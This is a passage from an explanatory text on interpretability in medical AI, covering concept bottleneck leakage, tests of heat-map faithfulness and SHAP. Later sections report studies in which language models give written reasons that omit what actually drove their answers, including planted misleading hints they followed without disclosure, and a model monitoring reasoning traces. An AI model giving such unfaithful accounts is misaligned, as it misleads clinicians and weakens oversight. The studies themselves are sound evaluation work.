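Some newer designs reduce that work by using models that other developers have already trained. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust in skin lesion diagnosis*, a model trained on images and text measures how closely a photograph matches each clinical finding, and a large language model then makes the diagnosis. Both steps use black boxes, so only the list of findings passed between them is readable.

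### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when the score for a finding carries information unrelated to that finding. Suppose narrowing can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the network can produce any number. It might give 1.1 to knees with mild arthritis and 1.4 to knees with severe arthritis, though the narrowing is the same in both. The model that calculates the grade can use the difference, while a radiologist would read either score as "about 1".

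Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for it in the same collection of knee X-rays. They built models that could use only one of the ten findings. Such a model should do no better than a grade calculated from the radiologists' own assessment of that finding. They compared two ways of training the models. In joint training, a single process adjusts both parts of the model to predict the grade. In independent training, the first part learns only to score findings, and the second learns from the radiologists' assessments. The typical errors were as follows.

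| Source of the findings | One finding | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Network, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Network, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model meant to use only one finding predicted the grade almost as well as a model using all ten, and much better than was possible from the radiologists' assessment of that finding. Its score must have contained other information about the grade. Independent training largely prevented this and raised the error with all ten findings by only 0.02, which seems a worthwhile trade for scores that measure roughly what they are named for.

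The table also shows that correcting all ten findings in the independently trained model would reduce its error from 0.44 to 0.16. But a radiologist who did that would already have done most of the grading, so the error after one or two corrections matters more in practice.

Leakage can occur even when a model's last step is very simple. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) describes a model for lung nodules on CT scans that calculates the chance of cancer from six findings, using a logistic formula that anyone could print. The six scores may still contain information beyond what their names suggest. The same paper cites two groups that in 2025 published ways to measure leakage between findings and from findings to the diagnosis.

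*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against removing leakage, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats some leakage as benign. One reason to tolerate it is that a list of findings may be incomplete, so the extra information can make the diagnosis more accurate. Leakage may be acceptable to a hospital that only wants a good diagnosis, but it is a problem for a radiologist who relies on the scores as an explanation.

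### When corrections make things worse

Correcting a finding can make a prediction less accurate, even if the correction is right. Suppose a knee's true scores are 1 for narrowing and 3 for bone spurs, which gives a grade of 2.3 in the simplified formula. The network scores them at 2 and 1, and the two mistakes nearly cancel out, giving a grade of 2.1. If the radiologist corrects only the narrowing score, the grade drops to 1.5.

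Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied this problem in breast ultrasound. Their models scored six types of finding from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast images, and then estimated whether a lump was malignant. The researchers simulated corrections by replacing some of the scores with experts' assessments. They divided the effects into harm (H), the average amount by which corrections increased the prediction error, and gain (G), the average amount by which they reduced it:

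error after correction = error before + H − G.

They compared two ways of training a model to take corrections. One minimised the average error over possible corrections, while the other minimised the error after the worst correction. Training for the worst case reduced harm, but it reduced gain by more in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were less accurate. The comparisons covered seven combinations of training data and three sets of test images.

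Suppose the error before correction is 0.50. A model with a harm of 0.06 and a gain of 0.16 has an error of 0.40 after correction, and one with a harm of 0.02 and a gain of 0.07 has an error of 0.45. A hospital that looked only at harm would choose the second model, although the first benefits more from a radiologist's help. By the same measure, it would prefer a model that ignored every correction, because that model's harm would be zero.

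Both models started from the same uncorrected predictions, so the comparison shows how they respond to corrections, not which would be better in use. Before any corrections, the AUROC was about 0.97 on one hospital's private images but only about 0.72 on a public set, and the models were weak at predicting the findings themselves. Lai and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, used simulated corrections. Radiologists at work would sometimes change a correct score and would probably miss some wrong ones.

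### When partial transparency helps

A grey box is most useful when its opaque part has a small task, its output stays within known limits, and people can check that output against observations. The transmission rate, b, in the epidemic model comes closest to meeting these conditions. A health agency could restrict b to between 0.1 and 0.6, which would keep the early reproduction number between 0.5 and 3 whatever the network's inputs, and it could check b against contact tracing within weeks.

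The opaque part of the knee model does much more, since it interprets the entire image. But a radiologist can check the same X-ray for a bone spur. Rounding each score to a whole number before calculating the grade would also limit leakage, though it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

The woman's chest X-ray is a harder case. A network could score fluid, the size of her heart and a few other findings, and a short formula could turn the scores into a risk of death. Her doctor could then check each finding. But the network's 28% may depend on something in the image that no radiologist has named. Developers could leave it out and accept a less accurate estimate, let it leak into the named scores, or give it a separate channel. Lai and colleagues took the third approach in experiments on bird photographs, using models with 32 unnamed numbers alongside 50 named features. With a design like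 that, the doctor could at least see how much of the 28% came from findings she could check.

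## Do explanations describe what the model computes?

A radiologist who doubts a knee model's score for bone spurs can look for the spurs on the X-ray. A heat map is harder to check because it is a claim about the network rather than the knee. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks to an expert. A heat map that marked fluid in the woman's lung when the network was responding to the portable X-ray machine would be plausible but unfaithful.

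Evaluators can check a model's predictions against what happened to the patients, but they have no comparable record for checking explanations of a black box. An explanation short enough to read must leave out nearly all of the calculation, and it is hard to tell whether it left out something that matters. Researchers can first test an explanation method on a model simple enough to read, where they know how much each input contributed. A method that fails there is not worth using, but one that passes may still fail on a neural network, so researchers also run indirect tests on the networks.

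### Deleting what the explanation names

If a heat map correctly shows which patches of an X-ray produced an output, removing those patches should change the output more than removing others. Suppose greying out the five patches that are brightest on the map lowers the woman's estimate from 28% to 12%, while greying out five random patches lowers it only to 26%. That is evidence that the map is correct, and repeating the test on many X-rays gives a score for the method that produced the map.

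But real X-rays do not contain grey squares, so the estimate may fall because the picture looks odd rather than because the square covers evidence the network uses. Filling the gaps with healthy-looking lung avoids the squares but makes the result depend on the filling. The test can also miss evidence that appears twice. If the woman has fluid at the base of both lungs and either patch is enough for a high estimate, greying out one patch does not change the estimate, even though the network responds to both.

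The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes methods that perform very well on some common measures but fail another test, because their maps do not depend on what the network has learned.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heat maps after each step. By the end, the networks could no longer classify images. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back through the network but drops the negative ones along the way, hardly changed. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also hardly changed.

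Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one. The pattern of positive and negative values in its maps lost all relation to the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But a person could still make out the photograph's bird in the map several steps later, and might have thought the explanation was sound.

They also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. They point out that if a map stayed the same after someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses of a set of CT scans, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

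Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a neural network. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any fluid, and a doctor could easily mistake these outlines for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the weight test depends on the images, which makes the earlier verdict on guided backpropagation less clear-cut. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects and the network had to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test, as did simple gradients.

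Passing the test is weak evidence for a method and cannot show that its maps are right. A program that used the weights to generate a random pattern would also pass, because changing the weights would change the pattern. Failing the test can rule out a method for a given kind of network and image.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can partly check explanations by training a network to rely on a known shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what the network is supposed to recognize. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand network sorted children by bone maturity, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. In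 other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

They then checked that each network had learned its shortcut. Adding the tag to new X-rays of older children had to switch the network's answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. For the sound comparison networks, adding any of the shortcuts had to change the answer less than 10% of the time.

The researchers measured how similar two heat maps looked on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. They regarded 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Its middle column covers simple gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image.

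| Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Network that used the tag, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that ignored the tag, against a map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| The two networks, on X-rays without a tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it, somewhat less strongly, when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the tag. On X-rays without a tag, the guided backpropagation maps from the two networks looked much alike. The other methods' maps differed more, but a hospital has no sound copy of its network to compare against. The blurred background was hard to detect with these methods, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

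The comparison on untagged X-rays is a hard test, because a reviewer who looked through enough images would eventually see the tag. Ribeiro et al. and Selvaraju et al. both found shortcuts by looking through explanations, but those shortcuts were easy to recognise as irrelevant.

People did not do much better in a follow-up study. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had not been told about shortcuts, the median answer for classifiers that relied on a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with an explanation. Explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifiers. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only TCAV, which measures how much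 an output depends on a concept the user names in advance, lowered the median to 2. Radiologists reading X-rays might do better, though they would also have more plausible features to be misled by.

The researchers checked for a suspected shortcut more directly than any heat map can, by pasting the tag onto an X-ray and seeing whether the model's answer changed. Explanations would be most valuable for shortcuts that nobody suspects, but these methods did worst on those. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some of the methods and proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect shortcuts. Both papers could be right if the maps contain traces of an unsuspected shortcut that people cannot pick out by eye.

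### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

Many medical studies use heat maps to show where a disease is. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods of making these maps on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air in the space around a lung) and one for pneumonia. They treated each pixel's brightness as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the area experts had marked. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map covers the marked area and little else, and is 1 for a perfect map.

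For comparison, they averaged the marked areas from all training and validation images into a single map and used it for every patient. They also trained other networks specifically to locate the disease.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average map for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
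| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI clearly beat the average map, which contains no information about the patient or the network. But XRAI failed the weight test on both sets of X-rays. Two other methods located pneumonia better with random network weights than with trained ones. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the weight test in 2018, passed it here, although the two studies used different images and criteria. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, but this is evidence only of its plausibility.

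They also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. For pneumothorax, only two of the eight methods produced maps with a similarity above 0.5, while networks trained to outline the disease reached 0.976. This result is harder to interpret than the others because two networks that perform equally well may use different evidence, and faithful maps would then differ too.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps with radiologists' markings. One group of radiologists marked ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a second group independently marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Of the seven heat-map methods tested, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the first group's markings, but its overlap with them was about a quarter worse than the second group's. The brightest point on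 its map fell inside the marked area 29% less often than the point the second group chose (95% confidence interval 15% to 43%).

Results were worst for small findings and those with complicated shapes. The network detected tubes and other support devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point lay on the device in only 36% of cases. However, Grad-CAM overlapped with the markings better than the second group of radiologists did for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

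These studies show that heat maps are unreliable for locating disease. They give less clear evidence about faithfulness, because a map can miss a finding for two very different reasons. Suppose the map for the woman's X-ray is brightest over her shoulder and not over the fluid in her lung. The map may be poor and the network may have used the fluid after all, in which case the hospital loses a good model if it rejects the network. Or the map may be accurate and the network may have used a marker that staff placed near her shoulder, so the hospital keeps a dangerous model if it blames the map. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell from the localisation scores which has happened.

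Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to follow a thin tube, so its heatmap may not show whether the network uses the tube itself. The network may also have learned how patients with tubes tend to look on an X-ray. Erasing the tube from the image and running the network again would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the estimate barely changed, the network was probably relying on something other than the tube.

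Good agreement with the markings can also be misleading. The average map of pneumonia scored well even though it did not depend on any network, so a heat map could score well just by highlighting the parts of the lung where pneumonia usually appears.

In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that analysed whole three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. A doctor could not use such maps to find a lesion, but the result does not show whether the fault lies with Grad-CAM or the network.

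Guidance for researchers has not resolved this. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) found no standard measures for evaluating explanations and proposed a 14-item checklist. One item asks researchers to report whether explanations are correct, and for images it suggests the same two measures that Saporta and colleagues used. On those measures, a heat map that correctly showed a network's reliance on a hospital tag would get a low score for correctness. The measures are still useful to report if researchers describe them as tests of localisation.

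### When explanations disagree

Two explanation methods often give different accounts of the same output. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The paper calls for measures for telling reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it, with a setting that controls how much more. This would spare a hospital some confusion, but the methods could agree and still be wrong if they made the same mistake.

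Brankovic and colleagues point out that some disagreements between methods matter little. One method may emphasize a patient's breathing rate and another the flow of oxygen, but both indicate trouble with breathing. They recommend checking whether methods pick similar features across a group of patients and whether they agree on which features raise each patient's risk. They also suggest resampling the data or retraining the model to see how much the explanations vary. These checks can expose an unstable explanation, but a stable one may still be unfaithful to the model. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced similar maps even after the network's learned weights were randomized.

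Explanations may also differ because they are designed to answer different questions. Suppose a record contains the same lactate result twice, once from the laboratory and once copied into the nursing chart, and a model uses only the laboratory entry. The model's average output is 10%, but it gives one patient a risk of 40%, so SHAP must allocate the difference of 30 percentage points across the two entries.

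The result depends on how SHAP fills in an entry it treats as unknown. The interventional version uses values from other patients, regardless of the known entry, while the conditional version uses only values that fit the known entry. Since the two entries are always identical, knowing one reveals the other.

| Entries known | Interventional version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
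| Laboratory only | 40% | 40% |
| Nursing chart only | 10% | 40% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |

In the interventional version, the laboratory entry adds 30 points whether it comes first or second and the nursing entry adds nothing, so the laboratory entry gets 30 and the nursing entry gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever entry comes first adds 30 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 15, the average over the two orders.

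Both versions follow the axioms, which govern how the software divides the points but not how it handles unknown entries. The interventional version describes which entries the model uses. If a nurse had mistyped the copied result, this version would correctly imply that fixing the error makes no difference to the 40%. The conditional version describes how much information each entry carries about the output, which may interest a researcher who has only the nursing charts. Only the interventional version accurately describes what the model computes. But it requires running the model on impossible records, in which a result and its copy differ, and a more complex model might behave erratically on them.

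Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on a class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. These methods divide the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the features, and a feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks are, these shares can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about how the model behaves, such as whether a small rise in a feature would raise or lower the output.

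For example, if a model uses only lactate and gives a patient a 40% risk against an average of 10%, the explanation must attribute all 30 percentage points to lactate. That share is the same whether the estimated risk is still rising with lactate at the patient's level or has peaked at a lower level and started to fall.

The theorem is about what the shares can guarantee, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most models in use. If developers have built a model so that higher lactate never lowers the predicted risk, for example, a doctor who knows this can rule out the falling curve, though that knowledge comes from the model's design and not from SHAP.

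### Testing whether a coarse explanation is useful

Hatherley and colleagues could accept most of these findings, because they claim only that approximate explanations can help people predict how a model behaves. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* is similarly practical and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both photographs and chest X-rays. Its maps may be too coarse to outline a tumour but good enough to show that a network relied on the corner of the film.

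Merry and colleagues argue that a feature attribution is not an explanation on its own, because it does not include a verifiable claim about how the model works. It can be evidence for such a claim, or help people reject a model trained on the wrong features. On this view, a bright area over the lung gives the doctor a hypothesis to test, such as that the estimate depends on the fluid at the base of the left lung.

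Testing such hypotheses in bulk would show whether explanations of a given model are good enough. Suppose a SHAP chart attributes 4 of the 11 percentage points in the boosted ensemble's estimate to the woman's fast breathing. A doctor might predict from the chart that the estimate would be about 7% if her breathing were normal. Running the ensemble with a normal breathing rate shows what the estimate would actually be. Evaluators could repeat this for thousands of patients, including some from other hospitals and some whose doctors disagreed with the model, and record how far off the predictions were.

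They would also need a simple baseline, like the average map Arun and colleagues used. For the ensemble, this could be one chart of average effects, the same for every patient. If people made better predictions with individual SHAP charts than with the average chart, the defenders would be right about this model. If not, the individual charts would do little except make people more confident.

Evaluators could plant different shortcuts in some copies of an image network and ask radiologists to find the shortcuts with and without heat maps. The radiologists would not know which copies were faulty, and the score should count false alarms as well as successes. Someone independent of the vendor should run these tests, because people can make explanations misleading on purpose.

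A hospital that can run a model with altered inputs could also let doctors do so directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model this way once people know what they want to find out. The doctor could change the woman's breathing rate on the screen and see whether the estimate changes, without SHAP. But the doctor could not try every combination of features, and an imperfect attribution might still be a good guide to what to try first.

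## Written reasons and internal features as newer kinds of explanation

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage, and it can give reasons for its answers in ordinary prose. Suppose a doctor pastes the record of the woman with pneumonia into one and asks whether to admit her. The model might answer yes, because she is over 65, is breathing fast and has high urea. This answer is easier to read than a SHAP chart, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions.

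The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what led to it. The model writes piece by piece, each time calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. After "admit her because", a likely continuation is a reason that doctors often give for admitting people, whatever in the record actually led to "admit". Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and this text becomes part of the input for the answer. It can therefore affect the answer, but so can anything else in the record, including facts that the reasoning leaves out.

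### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

To find out whether a stated reason matters, researchers can change one fact in a question and see whether the answer changes. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this with 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. They had a second language model rewrite each question with one fact removed, collected 50 answers to each version, and measured how far the answers shifted:

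effect = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y)).

P(y) is the share of answers choosing option y in the original question, and P′(y) is the share after the fact is removed. If a model recommends admitting the woman in 90% of its answers, but in only 60% when her urea is missing, the effect of urea is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. An effect of 0 means removing the fact did not change the shares.

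They also counted how often the model's explanations implied that each fact had influenced the answer. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two sets of numbers, so a model scores close to 1 if it mostly mentions the facts that matter most. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59.

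One question is about the long-term management of a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses further treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Almost all of them mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who used the explanation to decide what to double-check would have checked those two factors and missed her mental state.

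Like greying out patches of an X-ray, this method can miss a fact's effect when other facts carry the same information. Matton and colleagues also found occasional errors in the rewritten questions.

All three models are now old, and newer or larger ones might explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own answer to it. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But this was not a medical test, and editing a text to change an answer is a different skill from listing the facts that led to it.

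### Reasoning that ignores a changed fact

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions from four medical collections by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapping "mild" and "severe", or changing the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. Their figures for 11 openly available models are roughly as follows.

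| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new fact | 8% | 3% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 73% | 17% |

In one example, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. The model still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But the reasoning rarely mentioned the change, which is worrying. A model could take account of a new fact without writing it down, so Xu and colleagues ran two further tests. Deleting, reordering or altering steps in the reasoning made almost no difference to the typical model's accuracy, and neither did having the models answer without any written reasoning.

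They call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer, but they say this does not make it misleading. Most of the 11 models were small. The study also included three commercial models, but it recorded only their answers after each edit, so it cannot show whether their reasoning reflected the edits.

Other researchers delete the stated reasons and check whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 exam questions, then blanked out one reasoning step at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions, then deleted each concept from the question. The answer changed 23% of the time.

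An answer may rest on several facts and survive the loss of any one, so these low figures do not show that the other reasons were false. Bolla and colleagues found that the cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%), and suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. But easy questions often contain several clues to the right answer, and this would produce the same pattern. Their test is also crude. In their worked example, the concepts they "deleted" included DiGeorge syndrome, which was the model's own diagnosis and not a fact about the patient in the question as they give it.

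They also found that, on average, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. If a hospital gets a second opinion from a different model, agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either model's stated reasons are the real ones.

### Planting a misleading hint

A stronger test is to add a known cue to the input and check whether the explanation reveals it when the cue affects the answer, as Adebayo and colleagues did by pasting hospital tags onto X-rays. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each exam question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did so about half the time.

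Real records contain misleading statements too, such as a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one note to the next. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 questions to compare made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer with a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. They checked what the models disclosed on a subset of 1,153 questions.

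| Model | Chose the wrong answer: false evidence | Chose the wrong answer: assertion | Answer mentions the evidence | Answer mentions the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the false evidence did, and the models mentioned it less often. The effect also depended heavily on who made the assertion. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often than usual when the assertion came from an authority, but only 4 points more often when it came from the patient. If this holds in practice, a mistake in a specialist's letter is much more likely to spread than a patient's mistaken belief.

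The trace, which is the reasoning a model writes before its visible answer, was more informative. Between 81% and 98% of traces mentioned the misleading statement. To study the ones that did not, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces from the DeepSeek model that had ended in the wrong answer. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the misleading statement, and had the model finish it 30 times. The model still often reached the same wrong answer. The typical trace led to the wrong answer half the time once it was about a third complete if the misleading statement had been false evidence, and nearly three-quarters complete if it had been an assertion.

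In these cases the written reasoning did affect the answer, but it left out what had led it astray. This differs from the decorative reasoning that Xu and colleagues describe, probably in part because their models always had the full question and could work out the answer again. Linzmayer and Elhadad also selected traces on which the misleading statement had a clear effect. Whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer seems to depend on the question, so it is hard for a doctor to know how to interpret any one example.

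They then had another language model look for misled answers. Given the full trace of an open model and instructions on what to look for, it caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. From the visible answers alone, it caught at most 32%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were misled, the model would catch 78 of them from the traces and wrongly flag 45 sound answers. From the visible answers, it would miss at least 68. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their frontier models, according to company documents that Linzmayer and Elhadad cite, including two from 2026. A hospital using those models therefore could not monitor them this way.

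Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays, altering the text and images. They report that accurate answers often came with poor explanations, and that cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. They also warn that a model can mention evidence without using it. An explanation that mentions fluid at the base of the woman's left lung might depend more on the wording of the doctor's question than on the X-ray.

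Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. A doctor's question about a real patient doesn't come with a list of possible answers, and the patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, so the figures could be better or worse in a hospital.

### Putting another model's attributions into words

A language model can also describe what a different model did. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, argue that a SHAP chart is little use to a psychiatrist in a 15-minute consultation because it is just more data to interpret. They propose that a language model combine the chart with clinical guidelines and the patient's history in a short summary. They have not tested the proposal, and they list made-up content and poor faithfulness among its risks.

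Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, built a system of this kind for diabetes. A random forest makes the prediction and LIME explains it. A language model, which can look up passages in a medical reference collection, then does one of three things:

- it rewrites LIME's result in plain language and adds medical background
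- it makes its own prediction from the patient's data and explains that
- it answers the doctor's questions about the patient and the prediction

Written reasons are clearer than LIME alone, which gives only a list of numbers. A doctor could ask why a glucose level of 187 counts for more than a high body mass index and get an answer with references to check.

But the rewriting can add reasons that the forest never used. The language model is instructed to draw on relevant medical knowledge when it describes why the forest made its prediction. If LIME gives some weight to age, the text might explain that insulin resistance tends to increase with age. That may be medically correct, but the forest contains only splits on numbers and has no representation of insulin resistance. Any mistake in LIME's result also carries over into the text, where it is harder to notice.

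The second task raises a more basic problem. In their experiment, Mannocci and colleagues show the language model's explanation whenever its prediction matches the random forest's. The doctor then reads a language model's explanation for predicting diabetes next to the prediction of a random forest that may have relied on different factors.

A match also doesn't make the prediction much safer. The forest was right for 75% of the test patients, the language model for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. Out of every 100 patients, therefore, both were right for 64 and both were wrong for 18. A doctor who saw an explanation only when the two agreed would read a fluent argument for a wrong prediction about 22% of the time, only slightly less than the forest's overall error rate of 25%.

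In one published example, a language model makes a correct prediction but gives a wrong main reason for it. The model concludes that a patient has diabetes because her glucose level of 187 is above the range for prediabetes, which it gives as 110 to 125. Those limits apply to blood taken after fasting, but the glucose readings in the dataset were taken two hours after a sugary drink. For that test, 187 is within the range for prediabetes, and the threshold for diabetes is 200. A doctor who knew how the reading was taken could spot the error, but might miss it if shown only the number and a reference to a medical text.

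Developers could catch some of these errors by checking each sentence against the attribution. If a feature lowered the risk according to LIME, software could reject a summary stating that it raised the risk. This would make the text match LIME's result more closely, but it would not correct any errors in LIME's account of the forest. Mannocci and colleagues call their findings preliminary and did not test the system with clinicians.

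### Reading features inside a network

The methods so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs or its words. Another approach is to look at the activity in between. As the woman's X-ray passes through the image network, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns in this list. It rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

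x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Here x is the list of numbers from one layer, b is a fixed starting point, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers call the patterns features, though they differ from inputs such as age or blood pressure. There may be thousands of them, but for any one image nearly all the strengths should be zero. Training chooses the dictionary and the strengths to minimise

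‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|),

where x̂ is the sum on the right-hand side of the first formula. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is how far the sum is from the real activity. The second is a penalty on using many or strong features, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has only two units, with activity (3, 4.1), and b is zero. The dictionary contains the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Using A at strength 3 and B at 4.1 reproduces the activity exactly, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.71. Using C alone at strength 5 gives (3, 4), which has an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5. The total is 0.51, so training the autoencoder to minimise this total would favour C. If A stood for a feeding tube, B for fluid and C for a portable X-ray, the doctor would see the same activity described as a feeding tube and fluid in one case and as a portable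 X-ray in the other. The penalty favours the shorter description, which may not match how the rest of the network uses the activity.

The features in the dictionary come without names, so people or language models look at the images in which a feature is strongest and guess what those images have in common. If the top twenty X-rays for a feature all show feeding tubes, "feeding tube" is a reasonable name. The name may still be wrong, because patients with feeding tubes are often very ill and lying in bed, and the feature might respond to their posture.

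Researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing its strength and running the rest of the network. If setting the "feeding tube" feature to zero lowers the woman's estimate from 28% to 15%, the network was relying on whatever that feature represents. If the estimate stays at 28%, the feature may be active without affecting this output. To check that the feature is named correctly, they could add a tube to an X-ray that has none and see whether the feature responds. They should also change other features by the same amount, since any large change might disturb the network's output.

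Part of the activity always stays unexplained. The difference between the real activity x and its reconstruction x̂ may be small on average and still contain the signs of a rare disease, because learning a pattern that appears in one image in 10,000 barely reduces the autoencoder's average error. One check is to replace x with x̂ and measure how much worse the network performs. If its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the named features would be missing important information that the network uses.

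### Internal features in medical models

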